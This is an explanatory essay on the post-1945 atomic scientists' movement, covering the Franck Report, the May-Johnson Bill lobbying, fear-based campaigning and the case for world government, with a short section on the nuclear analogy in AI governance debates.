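# Atomic scientists, world government and preventive war: how experts on a technical danger come to make drastic policy demands, and what this implies for AI safety

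## Who were the atomic scientists, and what did they fear in 1945?

The atomic scientists' movement was a political campaign that scientists from the American atomic bomb project began in 1945, soon after the United States used the bomb against Japan. They warned the public and the government about what they had made, then asked for international control, which meant placing atomic weapons, materials and plants under an international authority. Many of them, and many intellectuals around them, went on to ask for a world government. A few people, mostly outside the scientists' organisations, argued that the United States should threaten or start a war while it alone had the bomb. These demands were drastic because they would have required states to give up core powers, halt a major technology or use force. People who fear a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now make some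 drastic demands too, and both they and their critics look back to the atomic scientists.

### The bomb and the project that built it

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. If enough of the material is close together (a "critical mass"), the reaction multiplies so fast that the material explodes.

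The hard part is getting the material. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium and behaves chemically like the rest, so a factory has to separate it by a very small difference in weight. The alternative is plutonium, which a nuclear reactor makes from uranium fuel. In 1940 nobody could produce either material on a useful scale.

The idea of an atomic bomb was no secret. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and physicists in several countries soon saw that it might make a weapon. The historian James Hershberg, in an interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation, calls the wartime work "mostly an engineering project", because the basic science was already well understood. The spending supports this. The United States had spent about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, and Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, estimates that about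 80 per cent of it went on plants for producing the nuclear material. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received 4 per cent. He explains Germany's failure in the same way. Its physicists were not so far behind, but the country never reached industrial production.

In August 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wrote a letter for Albert Einstein to sign, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which according to Hershberg did almost nothing for two years. British calculations then persuaded the Americans that a bomb was feasible, and in 1942 the Army took over the work under the code name Manhattan. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* describes three main sites. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico turned both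 into weapons. A smaller site, the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, ran the first reactor in December 1942. By 1945 it had largely solved its main problems, so its scientists had time to think about what would come after the war.

Los Alamos produced two bomb designs. The uranium bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, as in a gun. That method would not work for plutonium, so the second design used explosives to squeeze a plutonium core. The designers were unsure enough about this design to test it in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. The United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. By the end of the year, the two bombings had killed more than 200,000 people.

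### The people

General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, commanded the Manhattan Project and enforced its secrecy. According to Byers (2002), *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, the Army ordered the younger Chicago scientists to meet only in twos and threes, and they ignored the order. J. Robert Oppenheimer, an American physicist, directed Los Alamos and afterwards advised the government. Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist, worked under him and became the best-known advocate of the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

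The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was the elder of the group. He escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, visited Los Alamos, and reportedly reminded Teller of his own earlier opinion that nobody could make a bomb without turning the whole country into a factory. Bohr was the first of them to raise the problem of a post-war arms race with heads of government.

The central figures at Chicago were Szilard, James Franck and Eugene Rabinowitch. Franck, a German émigré, had won the Nobel Prize in physics. Rabinowitch, a Russian-born chemist, did much of the group's drafting and later edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the movement's journal. Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, had led wartime work on separating uranium isotopes at Columbia University.

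Two of the most famous figures, Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell, did not work on the bomb. Einstein signed the 1939 letter, and in 1946 he became chairman of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, a fund-raising body. Mian, Prager and von Hippel (2021) point out in *Once More Into the Breach* that nearly all its members had been in the weapons programme. Russell, a British philosopher and logician, comes into the story over the question of war with the Soviet Union.

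*The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), an undergraduate thesis on the atomic scientists' movement, describes its members as mostly young working scientists. Of 23 delegates at the Washington office in November 1945, only six were 35 or older. Oppenheimer and the other laboratory heads who already advised the government stayed out of the movement.

### What they believed in 1945

Most of these scientists agreed that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for long, that there would be no adequate defence against it, and that an arms race would follow unless governments agreed to prevent one. Seven members of the Chicago laboratory had already made these points in a memorandum to the Secretary of War in June 1945, five weeks before the first test.

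*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could not protect the American lead for more than a few years, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts by 1940 and could retrace the American steps. Buying up the world's uranium would fail too, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was unlikely to have none. In the report's estimate, another nation might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime research for the government, had also written of three to four years in late 1944. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive), written by government advisers in 1946, noted that opinions differed and predicted a profound change within "five to twenty years". The Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.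 Spies helped, though Hershberg also credits the Soviet physicists.

Several of the scientists worried most about a bomb that an enemy had smuggled in during peacetime, so their case against defence did not depend on missiles, which hardly existed. Szilard wrote in March 1945 that the long American coastline would make such smuggling almost impossible to stop. That autumn 515 scientists who had done war research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called for international control. In The Harvard Crimson's *Savants Seek International Atom Control* (1945), the physicist Louis Ridenour, whose paper accompanied their statement, warned that a bomb would fit inside a grand piano. He thought a search thorough enough to find it would make ordinary life close to intolerable.

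Scientists who had supported using the bomb shared this view. In June 1945 the government's scientific panel, made up of Oppenheimer, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi, saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" of the bomb. Two months later, in a letter from Oppenheimer (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee*), the four told the Secretary of War that they did not expect anyone to find a countermeasure good enough to prevent the delivery of atomic bombs. They added that they could not promise the United States a lasting lead, and that a lead would not protect it anyway.

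Franck and colleagues argued that having more bombs would not make a country safe. They did not trust what strategists now call deterrence, the idea that fear of retaliation would hold off an attacker. A weaker rival that expected to be outnumbered would be tempted to strike suddenly, with bombs already hidden in American cities, and the United States would have trouble hitting back at a large country with scattered industry. Without an agreement, the only protection they saw was to scatter American industry and population until no 500 square miles were worth destroying. They knew how "staggering" that would be, and included it to show the alternative to a treaty.

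By November 1946 the Emergency Committee had summarized all this in six statements for the public, which Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) printed. The last was that no solution existed except international control and, in the end, the elimination of war. In a fund appeal two months later, Einstein (1947) stated the premises as "there is no secret and there is no defense".

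That conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, also thought the monopoly would be brief. Byers quotes his conclusion from 1946, that the United States should hurry, while it still could, to set up a world police with atomic bombs and an air force spread over the earth. A short monopoly was a reason both to negotiate quickly and to use the advantage quickly. The people who later argued for preventive war reasoned from much the same facts.

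### Terms

In the 1940s, *international control* meant putting atomic weapons, and the materials and plants used to make them, under an international authority. In 1946, for example, American officials proposed an agency that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous factories. States would keep their armies and other powers.

*World government* goes much further. It means an authority above states, with its own laws and force, at least over armaments and war. Four scientists at Oak Ridge, whose letters Inkstick has described, wanted every nation to hand over its power to declare war and keep armies.

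A *preventive war* is one that a state starts against a rival that is not about to attack, to stop it from becoming dangerous later. Bombing Soviet laboratories in 1947 to avoid facing a Soviet bomb in 1950 would have been preventive war. A *pre-emptive strike* is an attack on an enemy who seems about to attack, such as a raid on bombers while their crews load them. People often confuse the two, but pre-emption is much easier to justify, both in law and in common opinion.

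An *ultimatum* is a demand backed by a threat of war. For example, Franck and colleagues wrote that after demonstrating the bomb, the United States might tell Japan to surrender, or at least to evacuate a certain region, and threaten to destroy that region if Japan refused.

### Dates, 1944 to 1955

The table begins with Bohr's first approach to heads of government and ends with the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. Its account of the diplomacy follows *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

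| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May to September 1944 | Bohr puts the danger of an arms race to Churchill and then Roosevelt, who together reject his proposal for openness with the Soviet Union |
| 8 May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| 11 June 1945 | Franck's committee at Chicago finishes its report |
| 16 July 1945 | First test of an atomic bomb, in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
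| Autumn 1945 | Scientists from the project's laboratories found the Federation of Atomic Scientists |
| January 1946 | The United Nations sets up an Atomic Energy Commission |
| June 1946 | The United States presents the Baruch Plan for international control; the Soviet Union answers with a plan of its own |
| August 1946 | Congress places American atomic energy under a civilian commission |
| End of 1946 | The negotiations on international control have failed in substance |
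| 29 August 1949 | First Soviet test; the American atomic monopoly ends |
| January 1950 | President Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb |
| November 1952 | First American test of a hydrogen device |
| July 1955 | Russell publishes a manifesto against nuclear war, which Einstein had signed days before his death |

### Why the episode comes up in debates about AI

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, complains that comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are now everywhere in American policy debate. A congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024 to win a race for advanced AI, while others cite the bomb as a warning. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders wrote that they might be close to automating AI research and asked the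 US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing it. People who build a technology and then ask governments to restrain it invite comparison with 1945. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, finds that AI developers give much the same reasons for carrying on as the bomb's makers did, including the belief that nobody could stop the discovery and the fear that an enemy would get there first.

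Zaidi and Dafoe chose to study the years after the war because great powers then seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology, and influential people in the United States considered giving up its nuclear monopoly. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that their arguments often do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Some works use the history to show what will fail, and others use it to make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss.

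There are still good reasons to be cautious about the comparison. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reject the nuclear framework for AI in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Zaidi and Dafoe find the history useful but also list differences between the two cases. Private companies do most of the work on AI, whereas states owned the early atomic plants. Inspectors can look for a uranium factory more easily than for dangerous software. By the time the atomic scientists began to campaign in public, everyone had heard of Hiroshima, while the accidents people fear from AI are still largely theoretical.

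## How did laboratory scientists become a political movement?

Until August 1945 the bomb was secret, so scientists who worried about its consequences could only write to their superiors or try to reach a minister. Several did, without success. Drueding attributes the scientists' later turn to public politics partly to these failures and partly to frustration that senior scientists stayed silent in public.

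### Bohr's mission

When Bohr reached England in the autumn of 1943, British officials told him how far the atomic bomb project had got. Oppenheimer described what followed in lectures that The New York Review of Books later printed. Bohr was certain that, as things stood, the alliance with the Soviet Union would not survive the peace, and he expected an arms race.

Bohr's remedy was openness. He argued that control of atomic energy could work only if each country could see what the others were doing in industry and military preparation as well as in science. No government would agree to that without a guarantee of its own security, so he wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to raise the matter with Stalin early, while Stalin was still an ally and before the bomb existed. Bohr published the memoranda in which he made this case in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950). In one he pointed out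 that no power could judge whether the others were sincere until they all began to discuss concessions. In another, from March 1945, he warned that a late approach might look like "an attempt at coercion".

Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who knew Roosevelt well, took the idea to the President early in 1944, and Bohr took an encouraging message back to London. Bohr's meeting with Churchill that spring went badly. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had not prepared him for it, the two of them bickered, and Bohr could hardly speak. Bohr (1944) tried to repair the damage in *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, assuring Churchill that he had not meant to comment on the Anglo-American arrangements and that handling the situation was a matter for statesmen alone. Oppenheimer knew of no reply to the letter.

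Roosevelt was friendlier when he talked with Bohr at length in late August, and Bohr left greatly encouraged. Three weeks later Roosevelt met Churchill at Hyde Park, his home in New York State. Both men initialled a note, which Atomic Archive reprints as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), rejecting the suggestion that the world should be told about "tube alloys", the British code name for the project. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

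Oppenheimer thought Roosevelt and Churchill had misunderstood Bohr, who wanted a private conversation with Stalin first and a public explanation only if it went well. But Bohr had also suggested that scientists of different countries, who knew and trusted one another, might make the first informal contacts, and the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza had recently invited him to Russia. In wartime that was enough to make him look like a risk. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), written a few days after Hyde Park, records that Roosevelt had apparently claimed to know nothing when Frankfurter raised the subject with him. The suspicion passed, but Bohr never got through to the President again and never managed to see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War.

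We cannot know whether an early approach to Stalin would have changed anything. Bohr's case depended on the hope that a generous offer would alter Soviet policy, and he knew that openness was out of character for the Soviet government.

### Reports and a petition from Chicago

The scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory worked through committees. In November 1944 a group under Zay Jeffries, a metallurgist from General Electric, finished a report for Arthur Compton called *Prospectus on Nucleonics*. Most of it concerned postwar research and industry, for which the committee wanted generous government support. In the political section, the committee predicted that other nations would also develop atomic weapons and asked for an international administration with police powers to control them. Compton's superiors took little notice of the report.

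Franck's committee had a more urgent question. On 2 June 1945 Compton briefed the laboratory on the findings of the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on the bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Franck's committee finished its report within nine days.

Franck and colleagues' recommendations depended on whether an international agreement seemed possible. If it did, they wanted the United States to show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, and to offer to renounce it if other countries would. The United States might then use the bomb against Japan, provided that the United Nations and the American public approved. If an agreement seemed unlikely, they thought even a demonstration unwise, because it would start the arms race at once. They preferred to keep other countries guessing and use the delay to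 increase the American lead, since they thought a really substantial stockpile was five or six years away. They wrote that this part of the argument held "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations".

They also sketched how control might work. An international board could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough to separate isotopes on a large scale. That would be simple but would rule out nuclear power. Alternatively, the board could allow unlimited production and track every pound of uranium mined. To stop a country from stockpiling the product, it could require producers to dilute it, so that anyone who wanted to make bombs would first need two or three years to develop a way to purify it. Any method would need inspectors to enforce it, because no country could rely on another's signature for its survival.

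The committee's members wrote as a few citizens who happened to be the only people who knew of a danger, and they did not claim authority on policy. Their advice had no visible effect.

Szilard went higher, taking a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, but failed to persuade him. He was a difficult emissary. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, reports that he once gave his hobby on an Army security form as "baiting the brass". In July 1945 he organised a petition to President Truman, which 70 scientists signed. Franck's committee had argued mainly from strategy, but the signers argued on moral grounds. They held that attacks on Japan "could not be justified" unless the government first published its peace terms in detail and gave Japan an opportunity to surrender (quoted in the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*). The petition went through Army channels,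 and Truman never saw it.

### The associations and the federation

The bombing of Hiroshima made the atomic bomb public, but the scientists stayed quiet for two months. Szilard later explained that the War Department had asked them to exercise "the greatest possible reserve". They used the time to form associations at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and the other laboratories. Drueding finds the associations' membership hard to estimate, though more than a hundred people reportedly signed one Oak Ridge petition. On 31 October 1945 delegates from all the main sites founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists in Washington. Its headquarters was a small office with one secretary.

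William Higinbotham, its first chairman, wanted to admit scientists who had not worked on the bomb. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None*, he feared the group would fall apart as its members went back to their universities, and he thought the issues concerned other scientists too. Some members objected that they would lose the special standing they had from building the bomb. For a few months the old federation continued inside the new one, the Federation of American Scientists, before the two merged. By 1946 it had around 3,000 members.

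### The May-Johnson Bill

These associations became lobbyists in response to a bill in Congress. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill, a plan for domestic atomic energy, on 3 October 1945. War Department lawyers had drafted it with the Interim Committee, and President Truman urged Congress to pass it.

The bill would have put a part-time commission, with a full-time administrator and deputy, in charge of all uranium ores, plants, stocks, patents and technical information. The commission would have had complete power over research involving fission on any scale. Military officers could have held the two full-time posts, although the bill did not require it. In Drueding's account, anyone who broke a security rule would have risked ten years in prison and a fine of $100,000, and anyone who passed on information to endanger American interests would have risked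 thirty years and $300,000. Garisto, writing for the American Physical Society, puts the lesser fine at $10,000.

Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge saw the bill as an open grab for power by the Army, though Drueding does not. The Army had kept them in separate compartments throughout the war, and they expected more of the same under a military administrator, with secret research and decisions that voters could not examine because the facts were classified. They were even more alarmed that the bill contained nothing about a future international agreement and hardly anything about peaceful uses. Howard Curtis, a physicist at Oak Ridge, said that a foreign scientist who read it would conclude that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way".

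Bush, Conant and Groves testified for the bill. They thought that only a government body with sweeping powers could prevent misuse, and Bush added that in a nationalistic world every nation would try to catch up. Oppenheimer supported it for more practical reasons. The laboratories needed a legal basis quickly or their work would stall, and he thought the country needed domestic arrangements before it could negotiate abroad. He told a congressional committee that "you could do almost anything under that bill", and that a wise commission would have the freedom to act well. The younger scientists objected to that freedom. Oppenheimer and the other senior advisers had worked with officials for years and trusted them, whereas most of the younger scientists had dealt with the Army only through its censorship.

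The quarrel reached a crisis within a week. May held one day of hearings, on 9 October, and heard only supporters of the bill. On 11 October Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram for public release, calling the bill the result of "well-informed and experienced consideration". Compton did not sign, because he disliked the secrecy clauses. Herbert Anderson, a Los Alamos physicist visiting Chicago, wrote home that his confidence in these leaders was shaken and that he believed they "were duped". Los Alamos was divided. Oppenheimer had let his scientists there discuss their work freely with each other, and many of them were ready to believe him when he said that public opposition would do harm.

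### How the lobbying worked

By 15 October several scientists were working from a hotel in Washington. After they complained that one day of hearings was an abuse, May gave way, and Szilard, Anderson and Compton were among those who testified on 18 October. According to Garisto, scientists at the four main sites then agreed to send representatives to the capital and meet senators three times a week. They wined and dined politicians and explained the physics to them. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, supported them.

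Truman's own staff also criticized the bill. John Snyder, who ran the government's reconversion office, told him it did too little for peaceful research, and the President withdrew his support before the end of November. The Senate set up a special committee under Brien McMahon, a young Democrat from Connecticut, with the physicist Edward Condon as its adviser. Its members spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics. On 20 December McMahon introduced his own bill to create a civilian-run commission and provide for "the dissemination of scientific and technical information".

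The scientists also used their wartime record. In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify the Franck Report, so that the public could see that scientists had raised these problems before Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that the Army removed several purely political passages before releasing the report. In one censored sentence, which he deciphered from under the ink in 2014, the committee said it feared that other nations would come to regard the United States as another Germany. The *Bulletin* printed the censored text in May.

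The campaign, run by a few hundred people with no political experience, took less than eight weeks from their first sight of the bill to Truman's retreat. Unlike most campaigners, they had a public in awe of them and senators who needed their help to understand the subject. Their demand was also modest compared with later ones, since it concerned one statute that one legislature could change.

### What the Atomic Energy Act contained

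In February 1946, news broke that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained atomic information, and supporters of military control pressed their case again. The Senate passed an amended version of McMahon's bill on 1 June. According to the encyclopaedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the House approved it by 265 votes to 79 after considerable manoeuvring. Truman signed it on 1 August, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

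Five civilians headed the commission, which controlled the production of fissionable material and made and stored the weapons. The armed forces could receive weapons only on the President's order. Groves resented the military's small role. The Act also met the scientists' complaint about diplomacy, because any later international agreement would override conflicting clauses in the Act.

The scientists got much less of what they wanted on secrecy. Congress changed the heading "dissemination of information" to "control of information" and created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making atomic weapons and producing fissionable material, whoever discovered it, until the commission released it. The FBI would investigate the commission's employees. A Military Liaison Committee could follow the commission's weapons work and object to its decisions. American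 officials could not share information on industrial uses with any other country until Congress was satisfied that safeguards existed, and this caused a rift with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. A person who passed on restricted data to injure the United States could face the death penalty, while the maximum sentence in the bill the scientists had defeated was thirty years.

The National WWII Museum judges that the scientists succeeded in their broader mission. They did succeed on the question of who would run the programme, but the spy scare reversed much of what they had won on freedom of research, which many of them had cared about just as much.

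### Fear as a method

The movement's programme went beyond the domestic fight. Garisto gives its slogan as "NO SECRET; NO DEFENSE; WORLD CONTROL!" Its leaders thought they had to frighten people to win world control. Harold Urey opened a January 1946 article in *Collier's* magazine with "I write this to frighten you". Scientists gave the same message to citizens' groups and on the radio, often by describing what one bomb would do to the city they were speaking in.

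The campaign's main text was *One World or None*, a one-dollar paperback that the Federation published in 1946. It sold 100,000 copies, and its contributors included Einstein, Bohr, Oppenheimer and Szilard. The physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described the effects of a single "small" bomb on New York, and Louis Ridenour explained why no defence would be good enough. A short film with the same title laid the area of destruction in Japan over maps of American cities.

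Reviewers passed the message on. Time's *World War III Preview* reported that Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate who had recently visited the Soviet Union, thought the Russians might have a bomb in three years and scoffed at Groves's estimate of 20 to 60. It also reported Urey's prediction that Americans would lose their liberties to a military dictatorship long before any bombs fell. The proposed remedy was a world government strong enough to make war impossible.

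The Chicago association and the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists also kept the campaign going. The association had started the *Bulletin* in December 1945, with Rabinowitch and the physicist Hyman Goldsmith as editors, and the June 1947 cover showed a clock at seven minutes to midnight. The Emergency Committee raised the money. In a telegram of May 1946, Einstein asked for $200,000 to teach Americans that "a new type of thinking is essential" for survival. Drueding writes that financial and political troubles had essentially shut the movement down by 1950.

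Historians disagree about whether the fear did any good. Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), the standard history, credits the scientists with making the public understand that the monopoly would not last and that no defence existed. Smith was an assistant editor of the *Bulletin* in the 1940s and sympathised with her subjects. In one of her few criticisms, she doubted that people would go on respecting science if one group of scientists drew conclusions from "scientific facts" that another group contradicted, as had happened over the May-Johnson Bill.

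In *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), Paul Boyer argued that the scientists had raised public anxiety but could not steer it, and that once the Soviet Union became the obvious enemy, this anxiety helped officials win support for more and bigger bombs. *One World or None* lends his argument some support. In its introduction to a later reprint, the Federation conceded that none of the contributors foresaw the Cold War and that they hardly treated Russia as a potential enemy. Their readers soon did, and someone who believes there is no defence against an enemy's bombs may well prefer a larger arsenal to a world authority.

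Jessica Wang puts more of the blame on anti-communism. Her *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999) describes how loyalty investigations broke up the scientists' left wing, and *Scientists and the Problem of the Public in Cold War America, 1945–1960* (2002) examines how far scientists trusted ordinary citizens to judge such questions. Megan Barnhart Sethi's *Information, Education, and Indoctrination* (2012) studies the Federation's communication strategies. Sethi has also written about the scientists' dealings with the Advertising Council, the advertising industry's public-service body. The campaigners had believed that the facts alone would persuade people, but they ended up asking advertising professionals how to promote a policy.

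Boyer's charge is the most serious, but it is difficult to prove because one would have to separate the fear that the scientists spread from the fear that Soviet conduct in Europe, and then the Soviet bomb, would have caused anyway. The scientists' two campaigns don't settle the matter either. They won the domestic fight mainly with arguments about military rule and free research, so that victory is little evidence of what fear achieved. Fear was central to their failed campaign for international control, but the decision there lay partly with Stalin, whom their American audiences could not influence.

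## Why did many conclude that only a world government could prevent atomic war?

The movement's slogan called for world control of atomic energy, and most members at first had in mind an international agency with inspectors. But a government that kept its army could throw the inspectors out, seize the plants and build bombs, and the agency could do little except protest. Only a body with more force than any state could stop that government. Einstein, Szilard, Urey and Teller all publicly supported such a body in the years after the war, and some people had wanted one long before Hiroshima.

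### The argument, step by step

None of them wrote the case out formally. Put together from their articles, it goes like this:

1. The United States cannot keep the secret, and other great powers will have atomic bombs within a few years.
2. No defence will stop enough of the bombs.
3. A war between powers that have the bomb would therefore be far worse than any earlier war.
4. As long as great powers keep their sovereignty and their armies, they will sooner or later fight one another.
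5. A treaty on atomic weapons alone will not hold, because states that still expect war will cheat on it or leave it.
6. Only an authority above states, with its own law and force, can prevent war between them.
7. The great powers must therefore set up such an authority, and quickly, before several of them have the bomb.

The atomic scientists agreed on the first three steps. Those steps show how bad a war would be but not how likely it is, so the political conclusion rests on the later ones. If sovereign powers are certain to fight and only a higher authority can stop them, it does follow that lasting peace requires one.

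The last step needs further support, because trying to build a world government makes sense only if the attempt has some chance of success and does not itself bring war or tyranny closer. The advocates mostly responded by arguing that a world government would come either by agreement or through war. In a November 1945 article, which Green (2003) reprints in *Albert Einstein*, Einstein predicted that if agreement did not produce a world government, war would, because one power would end up ruling the rest. In 1947, Szilard similarly thought a world government likely before the century was over, and asked only whether people could get it without a third world war.

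The argument for world government works even if war between sovereign powers is not certain. If, for illustration, the chance of a great-power war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63 per cent. But a world government would also have some chance of breaking down into civil war each year, and its advocates rarely compared the two risks.

### What the different advocates stressed

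Less than two weeks after Hiroshima, Norman Cousins published the editorial *Modern Man Is Obsolete* (1945) in the *Saturday Review*, which he edited. He wrote that no power in history had ever kept a new weapon to itself, and that trying to do so would only spur others to develop it. He asked readers to set aside every economic and humanitarian argument for world government and consider only the problem of policing the atom. He concluded that "the greatest obsolescence of all in the Atomic Age is national sovereignty".

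Cousins also thought war might end because atomic energy could end scarcity. He borrowed from the biologist Julian Huxley the idea that people have a general aggressive tendency but no specific instinct for war, and he believed that competition for scarce goods had usually turned that tendency into fighting. This was by far the weakest part of his case, since nobody had yet produced useful power from the atom and Einstein expected none for a long time.

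The writer Emery Reves supplied the claim that sovereignty causes war. In *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945), he argued that wars happen wherever sovereign groups, whether tribes, cities or nations, come into contact without a common law. Cities stopped fighting each other when a larger state took over their right to make war, and he thought nations would have to give up that right in the same way. He thought treaties would not be enough, because the parties remain judges of their own conduct.

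Reves had finished the book before Hiroshima, but *The Scapegoat* (1947), a review in The Spectator, noted that its great success came only afterwards. Justice Owen Roberts and Senator J. William Fulbright were among the signers of an open letter that recommended the book and contrasted the "Peace by Luck" offered by the United Nations Charter with "Peace by Law".

Einstein had also held this view for years. Green's anthology includes a 1923 letter resigning from a League of Nations committee because it was not seriously working for an authority superior to the state, and a 1934 essay calling for an international court with its own police force. In 1945 he told the *Atlantic Monthly* that the bomb had made an old problem more urgent without creating a new one, which was consistent with these earlier writings. At the time he was less pessimistic than many about atomic war, which he thought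 might kill two-thirds of humanity but leave survivors able to rebuild civilisation. By 1947 he expected little of civilisation to survive.

His long commitment does not make him wrong, but it does affect how much the agreement of so many eminent people should count. They learned from the bomb how destructive war could be, but nothing new about whether sovereign states must fight.

Among the project's scientists, Szilard gave the most thought to the weakness of treaties. In his essay in *One World or None*, he asked whether inspection could prevent an arms race and suggested that governments might invite their own scientists and engineers to report secret violations. He regarded inspection mainly as a way to gain time. Urey had more faith in frightening people into accepting a world government, and by 1947 he wanted the willing countries to begin without the Soviet Union. Teller wrote in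 the *Bulletin* that December that atomic scientists had a duty both to continue atomic work for the government and to campaign for world government, and he saw no conflict between the two.

The timetable is a serious difficulty for the argument, because a shorter American monopoly makes a world government more urgent but leaves less time to create one. Fritz Bartel's *Surviving the Years of Grace* (2015) follows the idea from 1945 to 1950, when Americans were estimating how long the period of grace would last.

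Einstein disagreed with people who preferred gradual steps. He argued that a slow approach led towards war, because in the meantime the United States would go on holding the bomb without giving others a convincing reason, and suspicion would grow.

### Three versions

The phrase "world government" covered proposals that asked very different things of states.

#### An authority over security only

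In the 1945 article, Einstein proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union found a world government and commit all their military strength to it. Because the Soviet Union lacked the bomb, he wanted the other two to invite it to write the first draft of the constitution. One American, one Briton and one Russian would then negotiate the text, because he thought a group of six or seven would probably fail. Smaller nations could join or stay out.

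Einstein would not give the secret of the bomb to the Soviet Union or the United Nations before a world government existed. He compared doing so to a man with capital who wants a business partner and begins by giving him half his money. Some readers took this as a defence of American secrecy. When the New Zealand Herald ran the article as *Control of Atomic Bomb* (1945), it added a statement from Einstein saying he wanted knowledge of such weapons to be used to bring about a central security organisation.

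Einstein's version of world government would have had power over military matters and could also have intervened in countries where a minority oppressed the majority. He gave Argentina and Spain as examples. He admitted that a minority ruled the Soviet Union too, but did not regard that as a threat to peace, and he never gave a rule for distinguishing these cases.

Einstein (1947), in a second *Atlantic* article also called *Atomic War or Peace*, dropped the power of intervention. He preferred to limit the authority to security, though he thought experience might show that it needed some economic powers. States would keep only local police. The authority would mix soldiers from different states and station them away from home, as the Austro-Hungarian Empire had done with its regiments, so that local loyalties would not influence them. No member could secede, and Einstein accepted the risk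 of civil war that this carried.

#### A full federation

A committee at the University of Chicago thought this was too little. Robert Hutchins, the university's chancellor, chaired it, and the Italian émigré writer Giuseppe Antonio Borgese was its secretary. It published its *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* in March 1948. The members believed that neither peace nor justice could last without the other. In their view, a government that only kept order would protect the existing distribution of wealth, and poor countries would have little reason to support it.

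Under their draft, the people of the world would elect one delegate for every million inhabitants. The delegates would form nine regional groups and elect a president and a council of 99 members. A court of 60 judges would hear disputes. The federal government would raise taxes, regulate trade, supervise money and review rules on migration. A small Chamber of Guardians under the president would control the armed forces, and a Tribune of the People would speak for minorities. Teller praised the draft in the *Bulletin*, arguing that Americans had to oppose Russia but could not win in the long run unless they also worked for something.

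#### A partial federation without the Soviet Union

By late 1947 the Soviet government had made clear that it would not join a world government. In an open letter to the United Nations that autumn, included in Green's anthology, Einstein called for the General Assembly to take the lead, with directly elected delegates and authority over the Security Council. If every sincere effort to win the Russians over failed, he wrote, the other countries would have to form a government without them. It should cover at least two-thirds of the world's main industrial and economic areas, stay open to other countries on equal terms, keep no military secrets, and let non-members send observers to all its meetings.

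Einstein admitted in the *Atlantic* that he saw "great peril" in forming a federation without the Soviet Union. A federation strong enough to be safe without the Soviet Union would also be strong enough to frighten it. He insisted that the federation must never act as an alliance against the rest of the world, and hoped that its members' varied interests would make it slower to attack than any single state. But Soviet leaders would have had to judge it by its size and who led it.

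| Version | What member states would give up | What they would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Security authority | Armed forces, military secrets, the right to leave | Economic system, domestic law, local police |
| Full federation | Armed forces, plus some control of taxes, trade, money and migration | Local government and much domestic law |
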